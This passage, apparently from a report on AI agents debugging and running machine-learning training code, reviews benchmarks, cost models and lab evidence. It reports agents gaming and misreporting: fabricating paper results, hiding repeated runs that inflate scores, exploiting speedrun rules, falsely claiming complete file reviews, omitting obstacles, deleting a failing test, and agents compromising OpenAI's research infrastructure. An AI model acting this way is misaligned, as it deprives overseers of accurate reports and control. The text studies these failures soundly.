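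The libraries that training code uses have a similar problem. Researchers have used language models for fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to expose bugs, but this can reveal only some silent bugs because there is no universal standard for correct output.

The planted bugs that an AI judge rated most realistic were the hardest to fix. Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of them, compared with 27% to 28% of the others. In one of the realistic bugs, the program switched the model into training mode only before the first pass through the data, instead of before every pass. The first validation check switched the model out of training mode, so part of it stayed frozen for the remaining 44 of 45 passes.

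Averages over all the planted bugs may therefore overstate how well agents find real ones. On the other hand, the agent that planted the bugs often added a comment with a plausible but false justification. This makes some planted bugs harder to find than real ones, because although people do write misleading comments, they seldom write one defending an ordinary mistake.

### What a small model learned from planted bugs

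An earlier argument was that AI systems could practise debugging on small programs even if large runs are too expensive to practise on. Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with only about 9 billion parameters. For practice they used 200 other ML projects, minus some that they kept for validation or excluded.

They first trained it to imitate more than 3,000 successful repairs, most of them by stronger models. It then practised on 40 projects by reinforcement learning, starting with one to five changes per project and working up to more than 30. In the harder stages, the reward for each attempt was

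½ × progress + ½ × share of bugs fixed

where progress is the recovered fraction of the lost score:

progress = (*m*_repaired − *m*_buggy) / (*m*_clean − *m*_buggy)

Here *m* is the project's score, and the researchers limited progress to between 0 and 1. Without the second half of the reward, the model could have earned the maximum by fixing the worst bugs and ignoring the rest. A trainer can calculate that half only if the bugs were planted, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program.

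After practice, the small model fully repaired 72.7% of one-bug projects, up from 13.6%. Its rate rose from zero to 22.7% on projects with five bugs, and from zero to 18.2% on those with ten. The 18.2% is four projects out of 22, one more than Opus 5.5 repaired. On the largest versions, the small model still repaired none, and every attempt ran out of turns or room for text.

The order of practice mattered too. A model that practised only on easy projects fully repaired no projects with five or ten bugs, and one that practised only on hard projects repaired just 22.7% of those with a single bug.

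Some of the gain may come from learning the habits of the agent that planted the bugs, since the same method produced the training and test projects. But the model's score on a test of real bugs in ordinary software also rose, from 24.3% to 33.0%, so it must have learned something more general. It did not become consistently better at building ML projects from scratch.

These results support the view that agents can acquire debugging skill cheaply. They don't show whether that skill extends to faults that appear only in runs on thousands of chips, because every project here was small enough to run many times in a few hours.

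### A test that became harder by design

Agents score lower on SilentTrain Bench because its tasks were designed to be difficult, so the scores are a poor guide to how often agents fail in general. *Aligning Autoresearch*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, describes the benchmark as part of an experiment on whether an AI agent can design difficult tests for other agents. The agent, which used Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, collected silent errors from TrainCheck's set of real cases and from the histories of public projects such as PyTorch. It turned them into ten repair tasks, looked at how AI models did, and made the tasks harder.

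At first it had little success. After five rounds, Muse Spark itself still scored above 92 out of 100. An AI judge reviewing the experiment's benchmarks flagged two tasks for using classic mistakes that the models had probably memorised. One was failing to clear the old gradient, the missing line described earlier.

The researchers then split the experiment into two branches and let the agent carry on alone in one of them. In the other, people told it to give the models a task lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by testing how the program behaved.

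| Model attempting the repairs | Agent working alone | Agent with human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The guidance made the tasks more like real engineering, so the lower scores are a reason to be wary of tests built from short excerpts. But the researchers gave all three instructions at once, so it isn't clear which of them lowered the scores.

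The test's tasks were selected for difficulty, so a score of 64.2 doesn't mean that agents miss about a third of all silent errors. The designer looked for tasks that models fail, and the researchers selected the valid version with the lowest Muse Spark score from each branch. An agent that can repair 95% of all silent errors would score zero on a ten-task test drawn entirely from the other 5%. The scores also include partial credit, so they don't measure the share of errors repaired in this test either.

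SilentTrain Bench does establish that these models can't reliably fix some silent errors, even when they have the information that something is wrong. But they are not the strongest models available. Other experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch* include the newer Muse Spark 1.3, and the paper gives scores for Claude Opus 5 on two of its other benchmarks but not on this one.

### From test scores to error rates

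The delegation condition depends on *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ, the probabilities that the agent and the human leave in an undetected error that ruins the run. None of these tests measures either one. If *b* is the probability that a worker writes a ruinous error into the program, and *m* is the probability that the worker then misses it, then roughly

*p* = *b* × *m*

The debugging tests give a rough idea of *m* for agents that know there is a bug. They don't measure *b*, because the bugs were already in the code when the agent started.

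The missing human figure matters a great deal, because an agent with the same test score could lose either more or less money than an engineer. Suppose that an engineer and an agent each write a ruinous error into 5% of programs, and that the agent misses 20% of these errors, about the share of bugs that Opus 5.5 left in the ten-bug projects. Then 1% of the agent's programs still contain a ruinous error (*p*ₐ = 1%). If the engineer misses 10%, *p*ₕ is 0.5%, and the agent adds $25,000 to the expected losses on a $5 million run. If the engineer misses 40%, *p*ₕ is 2%, and the agent saves $50,000. These figures are illustrative and ignore labour costs.

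Wu and colleagues asked a person to judge whether the bugs were realistic, but did not have people try to repair them. They compared the finished programs with entries on the Kaggle leaderboards, but those competitors were building their own models, not looking for someone else's mistakes. The published SilentTrain Bench scores are all from AI models. OpenAI recorded how long its researchers took, but only for bugs they had solved.

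Public accounts of bugs can't fill the gap. The BLOOM and gradient accumulation bugs show that people miss silent errors, but they became known because they were remarkable. They are therefore a biased sample, like tasks chosen because models fail them.

A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same programs, with equal access to logs and chips. It would include programs without bugs, to measure how often each side raises a false alarm or breaks working code. This would be expensive, because if five people tried each of 41 bugs and each attempt took a day, the human half alone would take 205 working days. At least the agents' half would also have to be repeated whenever a much better model came out.

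A company can justify using an agent as a second checker without this comparison. In the earlier example, an engineer ruins 1% of $5 million runs. An agent that caught only 16% of those errors, Sonnet 5's rate on the most realistic planted bugs, would prevent an average loss of $8,000 per run. The true rate could be lower, since the errors that get past an engineer are probably harder to catch than average and the agent would have no target score. But checking a few false alarms would cost much less than $8,000, so there is already a strong case for having an agent check an expensive run.

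## Errors that agents introduce and fail to report

An agent that repairs most planted bugs may still write new ones, and it then has no sign that there is a bug to look for. The debugging tests did not measure whether agents introduce bugs or notice the ones they introduce. The tests also scored the repaired program, but a busy engineer often sees only the agent's summary and has no reason to look further if that summary is wrong.

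### Bugs in the agent's own code

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases from 35 public software projects in which a developer's change introduced a defect and a later change repaired it. Human reviewers had missed the defects, which stayed in the code for a median of 88 days. Each agent received the project as it stood before the first change, with a description of the task. Hidden tests then checked whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had avoided the defect.

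Across eleven models, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. This means they avoided the defect in about a quarter of the tasks they completed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, avoided it in about a third of the tasks it completed.

In one case, the task was to change the order of two operations in a Python library. Users often supplied one of the inputs as a generator, which can produce its values only once. After the change, the program read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. Storing the values first fixes this in one line, but all eleven models missed it. A training program that reads its data from a generator can fail the same way, so every pass after the first trains on no data.

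Agents avoided 18.5% of the loud defects and 12.5% of the silent ones. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, those models repaired 91.2% of cases on average, so the difficulty is mostly in noticing the defects.

These figures don't measure how often agents write bugs. Every task involves a mistake that a developer made and the reviewers missed, so humans would score zero by design. The test also leaves out tasks where the developer avoided a mistake that an agent would have made. It covers ordinary software, not training code.

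Patel and colleagues also had three of the agents review and correct their own finished work:

| Model | Task completed, before and after self-review | Defect also avoided, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4%, then 69.8% | 18.4%, then 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8%, then 68.4% | 24.5%, then 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9%, then 57.1% | 17.0%, then 18.4% |

This comes closest to measuring whether agents add errors as fast as they remove them. After self-review, Opus 5 got 24 more cases entirely right but completed 20 fewer tasks. Sol got 12 more cases right but completed 31 fewer tasks. The tradeoff may be better than it looks, because a company's existing tests would probably catch many of the newly broken tasks but few of the hidden defects.

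Asking the agent at the start to consider unstated edge cases raised Sol's share of entirely correct cases to 31.6% and lowered its task completion by only two points. The same request made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

### A second agent as reviewer

A different model might catch errors missed by the model that wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this on 116 programming problems with two models, each reviewing its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code. The table gives the share of problems solved.

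| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Review by a different model worked better than self-review when GPT-5.5 wrote the program, but it made the results worse when Opus 4.7 wrote it. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence from the author. Opus 4.7 did slightly better writing the program alone than reviewing GPT-5.5's draft.

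Review was much less useful in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that an assumption behind their work is false. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs. Half were wrong, and each wrong program had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The four Claude models and three others accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A standard measure of such a reviewer is

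*J* = share of wrong programs rejected − share of correct programs rejected

A perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that tosses a coin scores 0. None of the ten scored above 0.15.

By contrast, a coding agent in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) rejected all 157 buggy programs and only 26 of 143 correct ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.82. It was allowed to run the code, but in 168 of the 171 sessions where it ran any commands, it overwrote the submitted code with a corrected version before running anything, so it never ran the original. The programs were short, self-contained exercises, so the agent had all the information it needed to work out the right answer. The *BOBA* result applies to reviewers with the limited information provided in that test. A wrong loss formula is closer to the bugs in the short exercises, while a false belief about what the labels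 mean is closer to the *BOBA* case.

Even a poor reviewer can pay for itself on an expensive run. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent writes a ruinous error into 3% of programs, and that a second agent rejects 55% of those programs and 41% of the correct ones, for a *J* of 0.14. Of every 1,000 programs, the second agent rejects about 414, and only about 17 of those contain a ruinous error. If an engineer spends $500 investigating each rejection and always recognises a real error, the review costs about $207 per program, excluding the second agent's fee. The review is then worthwhile for runs that cost more than about $12,500. But most of the benefit comes from the engineer, who would catch about 41% of the errors, rather than 55%, by investigating a random 41% of programs. An engineer who finds nothing wrong in 24 rejections out of 25 may also stop looking carefully.

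### Good scores for the wrong reason

A score that is good for the wrong reason is also a silent error. The score may be accurate, but the conclusion people draw from it, usually that a new method trains better models, is false. Nothing crashes and the loss or timing improves, so the usual warning signs are absent.

METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun produced several examples. The contest measures how quickly a model can be trained to a fixed loss. One of GPT-5.5's changes stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time, but it would be of little use outside the contest because ordinary training runs don't end at a preset loss.

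METR reran the agents' solutions many times to remove lucky timings, which left a speed-up of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. METR still needed the contest's human maintainer to separate brittle gains from real ones. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or roughly 0.9% and 0.5% of the training time. The maintainer called one of these changes the "coolest one". GPT-5.5 had measured where each training step spent its time and rewritten the code that loads the data.

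In a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 with a legitimate technique, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. But it also exploited the rules, sometimes unknowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work.

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a harder test from October 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently published and neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

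Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% at equal training time, because its method slowed training considerably. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reported better results because they had repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best scores. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up at all.

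If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best of two runs is on average 0.56*σ* above the mean, the best of five 1.16*σ* and the best of ten 1.54*σ*. So if the standard deviation is about one percentage point, reporting the best of ten runs makes a useless method look about 1.5 points better on average than a baseline that ran once.

Newer models also fell short of the published result, although they had probably seen the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments went badly. The method was known to work, so the most likely explanation is that Fable 5.1 implemented or tuned it badly. One of Owen's interviewees had worried that an agent's mistake could make a good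 method look like a failure.

### Reports that don't match the work

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. They found three main failures: fabricated results, experiments too small to support the conclusion, and experiments that departed from the plan.

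| Agent and model | Paper contradicts code or logs | False or faulty references | Experiments too small | Departs from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Some of the contradictions may be careless mistakes, such as a setting in the text that differs from the one in the code. In others, the agent made things up, including results for comparison methods it never ran. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examined 800 research attempts by eight systems, also found that fabrication rates vary substantially between them. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by measuring these rates and choosing its agent accordingly.

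Reading the papers alone did not reveal these failures. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Scores for all three agents fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. The two reviews used different systems, so part of the fall may be due to stricter reviewers. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers was good enough for a top conference.

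Agents may depart from a plan because they lose track of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged programs and managed chips without human help, but they stopped following some instructions after their software condensed a long history of their work to save space. In a training project, an agent could forget an instruction to keep test data out of training.

Agents also often give false reports when their task is to review files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to describe what their review had covered. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, but agents still left files unread in 67.9% of runs.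 They gave misleading reports in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In about two thirds of the misleading reports, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in the rest it didn't mention the unread files.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Under the proposal to have an agent check every expensive run, an engineer may skip a check if the agent reports that it read all the training code and found nothing.

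Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not get to work. These rates don't contradict the higher figures from tests of agents, because they count only blatant or consequential cases and most sessions don't involve reading a long list of files. But they suggest that those tests exaggerate how often an engineer will meet a serious false report.

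### Human error, independent checks and newer models

People who expect agents to take over this work can reply that engineers miss their own bugs too, and the 212 cases that Patel and colleagues collected are good evidence of that. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that human review of AI-written code has no future because agents write code faster than people can read it.

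Results on real bugs partly support this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs in proposed code changes. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were discovered only afterwards. Claude Opus 5, limited to its five main findings per change, caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, but missed about a fifth of the ones they had caught. Together, human reviewers and the agent would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone and, because of how the bugs were chosen, 50% for people alone.

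The agents did worse on large industrial codebases, where finding a bug more often required specialist knowledge, wider reading or evidence from running the program. A frontier laboratory's training code is probably more like those codebases than like a small public project. An agent therefore looks valuable as a second reviewer of that code, but risky as the only reviewer.

Hidden tests also help, but mainly against errors that somebody has anticipated. Someone had already run into each of the 212 defects and written the test that exposed it. Repeating a promising run with new random seeds guards well against lucky scores and costs little for small pilots. But no laboratory can afford to repeat a $490 million run, and repetition would not have exposed the speedrun tricks, because they saved time on every attempt. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that AI reviewers of research transcripts still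 miss many invalid steps, so companies cannot leave the search for such tricks entirely to AI.

Newer models are clearly better at finding bugs. Claude Opus 5 caught about one and a half times as many of the same real bugs as the older Opus 4.6, which caught 47.7%. The evidence that newer models also report their work more honestly is weaker. In the file reviews, Claude Fable 5 read everything in 47% of runs, more often than any other model, but about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or the latest Claude models, which may do better.

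Software can do part of the checking without any judgement. Smyth and colleagues used the record of an agent's actions to work out which files it had opened. A company could do the same for every review, or compare the number of runs in an agent's write-up with the number in the cluster's logs. These checks would have exposed the unread files and the undisclosed reruns. But deciding whether a real speed-up would carry over to a different model still took someone who knew the contest well.

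## What agents already do with real training runs

Companies already let agents manage some training runs. In 2026, agents launched small runs, judged the results and chose the next experiments, sometimes for weeks, while engineers intervened only occasionally. Agents also help with the largest runs, but people still decide what to launch. Nobody has published a fair comparison of how often agents and engineers ruin training runs.

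### Experiments on one chip

Karpathy turned his two-day experiment of March 2026 into a public project called autoresearch. It runs on one chip and has three main files. The first calculates the validation score, and neither the person nor the agent changes it during the experiment. The second contains the training code, which the agent edits. The third contains instructions in plain English. Writing them is the person's job: "the human iterates on the prompt", as Karpathy put it in the announcement that Garry's List quotes. The project's introduction by Karpathy (2026) describes a simple loop:

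1. The agent changes the training code.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It checks whether the validation score has improved.
4. It keeps the change if the score is better, discards it if not, and starts again.

Trying a bad idea costs about 23 cents at October's chip price of $2.74 an hour. The agent can restore the old code, make about 100 attempts a night and get an automatic score for each, so the loop meets all three of Karpathy's conditions for a task that AI can practise.

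Karpathy's agent spent about 48 hours on a 12-layer model and found about 20 changes that lowered the validation loss, according to VibeCodeHQ. All of them also helped on a 24-layer model. *AutoResearch*, a guide to the project, reports an 11% efficiency gain from them. The agent tried about 700 changes, so roughly one in 35 worked.

It also caught a bug in Karpathy's own code that he had missed for months, according to Data Science Dojo. The code had apparently been training usable models all that time, so the bug was probably silent. An agent that tries hundreds of small changes can come across an error that nobody suspected.

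The success on the deeper model supports Karpathy's plan to test ideas on small models and promote the best to larger ones. But that model had only twice as many layers, while the K2 team projected that the ranking of data mixtures would reverse between models that differed in size by a factor of 21.

The loop also can't separate real improvements from lucky results or from changes that happen to suit the validation data. The software company Red Hat ran 198 experiments without supervision and improved validation loss by 2.3%, according to Jam with AI's *Harness Engineering*. Shopify, an e-commerce company, tried a similar approach, but some of its reported gains came with a warning that they were probably overfitting.

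OpenAI gives its models comparable work in three tests. In the first, NanoGPT, the agent has one H100 chip and has to make a small language model reach a target loss as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

(*t*_baseline − *t*_trial) / *t*_baseline

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test.

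PostTrainBench Lite deals with post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills and behaviour. The agent gets a small open model, one H100 and five hours, or about $14 of chip time, to improve the model's score on a test of mathematics, coding or the use of software tools. It has to choose the data and the training method itself. Its own score is

(*S*_trial − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base)

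Here *S*_base is the original model's score, *S*_trial is the score after the agent's training, and *S*_instruct is the score of an existing version that follows instructions. If those scores were 20, 50 and 60, the agent would get 0.75. OpenAI caps the result at 1, so the test can't measure how far an agent surpasses the existing version. An AI judge gives zero to agents that cheat, for example by training on the test questions.

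The third test, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 problems in the style of Kaggle competitions, many from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI ranks each solution against strong solutions that it generated with extra computation, so the score doesn't compare agents with human competitors. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index that combines OpenAI's tests of AI research skills, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

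All three tests usefully measure progress on small runs. They leave out the problems of coordinating many chips, and an agent can fail repeatedly in them without serious consequences.

### A thousand experiments at Meta

*MLE Agents*, by Li, Liang and Raj, describes agents that work on a much larger commercial system. The agents improve a model at Meta that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type anything. The search system handles more than a billion requests a day.

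In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looks for ideas in Meta's code and in published research, then picks seven changes. The agents write the code for all seven and train the resulting models at the same time, each on 64 chips. They also run a control, called a variance probe, to show how much the score varies by chance. The median run takes about three and a half hours, including the wait for chips. The agents judge each model by

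0.3 × *E*_click + 0.7 × *E*_later

where *E*_click is the model's error in predicting clicks and *E*_later is its error in predicting what users do afterwards. They accept a change only if it lowers this combined error by at least 0.0005 compared with the control.

Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes, which reduced the combined error from 0.661 to 0.639. Several of these changes were designs that Meta's team had never tried. Meta then tested the final model on real users for more than a week. Search volume was 0.23% higher than with the existing model (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%).

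The live test is better evidence than the number of accepted changes. Engineers set the acceptance threshold at 0.0005, the average difference between past control runs. If such differences follow a bell curve around zero, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time, so 1,097 useless changes would produce about 230 acceptances. The agents' 1,097 changes produced 325, or 29.6%. Many of those 325 may therefore have passed by chance, and Li, Liang and Raj treat them as decisions about where to search next rather than as proven improvements. However, the live test compared the new model only with Meta's existing one, not with what engineers could have built using the same chips.

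Most attempts failed, but the failures were cheap. The chip costs in the table are estimates based on October's H100 price. The true costs were probably lower, because the hours include time spent waiting in the queue.

| | Completed runs, including controls | Failed or retried attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,252 | 2,798 |
| Total job time | About 5,000 hours | About 600 hours |
| Chip cost | About $877,000 | About $105,000 |
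| Average cost | About $700 | About $38 |

Almost all the failures came from temporary infrastructure faults. They lasted 13 minutes on average, and the system resubmitted the jobs automatically. Even a wasted full run cost only about $700. If an agent ruins 3% of such runs and an engineer ruins 1%, as in the earlier example, the agent's extra mistakes cost about $14 per run on average.

A wrong objective would have cost far more. An earlier version of the system judged changes only by how well the model predicted clicks. That score overweighted searches that were easy to predict, so improvements didn't reliably carry over to real users. The error was silent because the runs finished and the scores improved even though the agents were optimizing the wrong thing. Engineers diagnosed the problem and changed the objective. The same mistake in the later campaign could have wasted about $1 million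 of chip time, even though no single run cost much.

Meta's engineers set the objective and the direction of the search, and kept control of the final model review and the live test. They also intervened when the agents got stuck. For example, after the first version had tried eight changes to the optimiser without success, they directed it towards changes in the model's design. The live test showed that suggestions appeared more slowly with the new model, a delay that the agents' objective did not include. Meta accepted the delay in return for the extra searches.

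Engineers supervise another Meta system more closely. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves ad-ranking models. It edits and tests the code, does a short trial run, then submits the full job and monitors it. If something goes wrong, the agent decides whether the infrastructure or the training itself is at fault, and then retries, makes a repair or reports the problem. An engineer can approve, change or stop the project after each stage.

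Most of the runs this agent launched finished without human help. But it sometimes mistook a temporary infrastructure fault for diverging training and abandoned a promising idea, and it sometimes promoted a change based on a single run. Gao and colleagues extended the retry rules to address the first problem and added automatic repeat runs for the second. They attribute the system's reliability more to this kind of surrounding software than to the AI model's reasoning.

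### Usage inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent output a day at OpenAI's public prices. In the chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the figure was about $150 to $165 in early July. Willison's best guess is that it then rose because staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

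Neither figure measures how much useful work the agents did. Three hours of agent work add three hours to the total even if an engineer could have done the task in one, or if the researcher throws the result away. The number of experiments per active experimenter is a somewhat better measure, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company also had much more compute by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

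OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to classify what its agents produce. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. That category has grown since, but others have also grown notably, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is still a minimal share. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

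Anthropic made a stronger claim in June. According to The Decoder, it said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It is hard to tell from that percentage which decisions people made. If they made 5% of 1,000 such decisions, those 50 could include every decision to spend more than a million dollars.

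Both companies sell agents and choose which figures to publish, so OpenAI's less flattering findings are more credible. One is that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

### Evidence from the largest runs

An agent has launched training for a model that OpenAI sells. In July, OpenAI announced that a researcher had used a "fairly under-specified prompt" to ask GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, The Decoder reported. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the training program and check that it was running properly.

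OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed, because the company had used them to post-train Sol. The agent had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still called this "a huge deal" and estimated that the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. This example is good evidence that agents can repeat a known procedure on a real product, but weaker evidence about large new runs, where much of the difficulty is that nobody has a working procedure yet.

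Pretraining GPT-6 Astra was a much larger run, using more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $2.74 an hour each, the chips would cost at least $274,000 an hour. OpenAI also said Astra was the first of its models for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

"Supervising" could mean that the models watched the run for faults, or that they graded Astra's answers, a common way to provide feedback during post-training. Only watching for faults would be evidence that AI helps operate a frontier run, and even then, an agent that only raises alarms has much less responsibility than one that can restart the run.

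OpenAI doesn't claim that its tests cover managing large training runs. It cautions that Astra's NanoGPT score doesn't show that it can run frontier-scale pretraining, and the same caution applies to the rest of the suite. In two of the other tests, agents debug experiments and write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips. These skills would help on a large run, but none of the tests requires an agent to manage one.

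In July, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for AI self-improvement in its safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model the company has released at that level. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remains below it, according to the passages in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating reflects what OpenAI thinks the model can do and doesn't mean that it has operated a frontier run.

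The same document reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, as Mowshowitz notes. This matters to an engineer who leaves a run with an agent overnight, because the morning report could call the run healthy without mentioning that it had restarted three times or that an evaluation had failed.

Ordinary software already handles most crashes on large runs. The K2 team left engineers the harder decision of how far to roll back when the run kept failing. An agent could take over that decision, but the public accounts contain no evidence of an agent making it alone or launching a frontier pretraining run without a person's approval. Laboratories disclose little about their newest runs, so practice may be ahead of what they have published.

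### Run size or human approval

Whether agents need human approval currently depends more on the kind of decision than on the size of the training run. Meta's agents were free to launch a $700 run, but they could not change the objective or release the final model. OpenAI's agents can launch experiments and post-training jobs, while people decide whether to scale up or deploy. At both companies, people kept the decisions that commit a lot of money or affect many users, including some that involve no large run.

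Run size matters mainly because it changes how often approval is worth its cost. Suppose a review costs $1,500, as in the earlier example. Reviewing each of Meta's 1,097 experiments would have cost about $1.6 million, more than the chips cost. It made sense to review the objective before the campaign and the final model after it, and to let the agents handle everything in between. On a $490 million run, a hundred reviews would cost $150,000, or about 0.03% of the cost of the run.

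This fits part of Susan Zhang's view that small jobs are the most exposed to automation. Meta's agents trained eight models at a time on 64 chips each, for a total of 512 chips, which is the limit she gave for a single job. But a chip limit doesn't explain why Meta's teams chose to supervise the advertising agent at every stage and the search agents only occasionally, when the agents do similar work.

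An agent can also do damage beyond its own run. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with strict controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. These agents may have been models in training rather than assistants doing engineering work, but any agent with access to shared systems could disrupt work far more expensive than its own.

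Launching a frontier run is very expensive, and people also reserve that decision for themselves, so it is hard to tell whether companies keep people in charge because agents would make more mistakes or because they want someone to be accountable. If a company let an agent launch a very expensive run without approval, using a familiar recipe, that would show that cost alone is not the barrier. The closest example is Sol's work on Luna, but a researcher asked for that run.

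How much the approval protects depends on what the person can check independently. Meta's engineers found the slower suggestions through a live test that the agents did not run. Before a frontier launch, the main evidence comes from pilot runs, and agents increasingly write the code for those pilots and analyse the results. A person who approves the launch from the agents' summary could miss any silent errors that the agents missed.

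## Whether scarce computing power preserves jobs

Even a company that left every engineering decision to agents would have too few chips to run all the experiments it wanted. This shortage can slow AI progress without protecting engineers' jobs.

A shortage of computing power can limit the pace of research without preserving engineers' jobs. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month and employs 200 engineers to prepare them. If it replaces all 200 with agents that can prepare 10,000 a month, it can still run only 1,000, and its research goes no faster unless the agents choose better experiments.

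People can also keep jobs that AI could do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that "automatability does not imply automation", because companies may adopt AI slowly or regulators may require people to do the work.

### How far labour can replace compute

Researchers can sometimes manage with fewer chips by designing their experiments more carefully. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses about *σ*% more compute per worker. A standard formula that keeps *σ* constant is

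*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *γ* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. If *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of compute eventually limits *F* however much labour is added. The table shows how *F* changes as labour grows while compute stays at 1, with *γ* = 0.5.

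| Labour | Research effort if *σ* = 0.5 | Research effort if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

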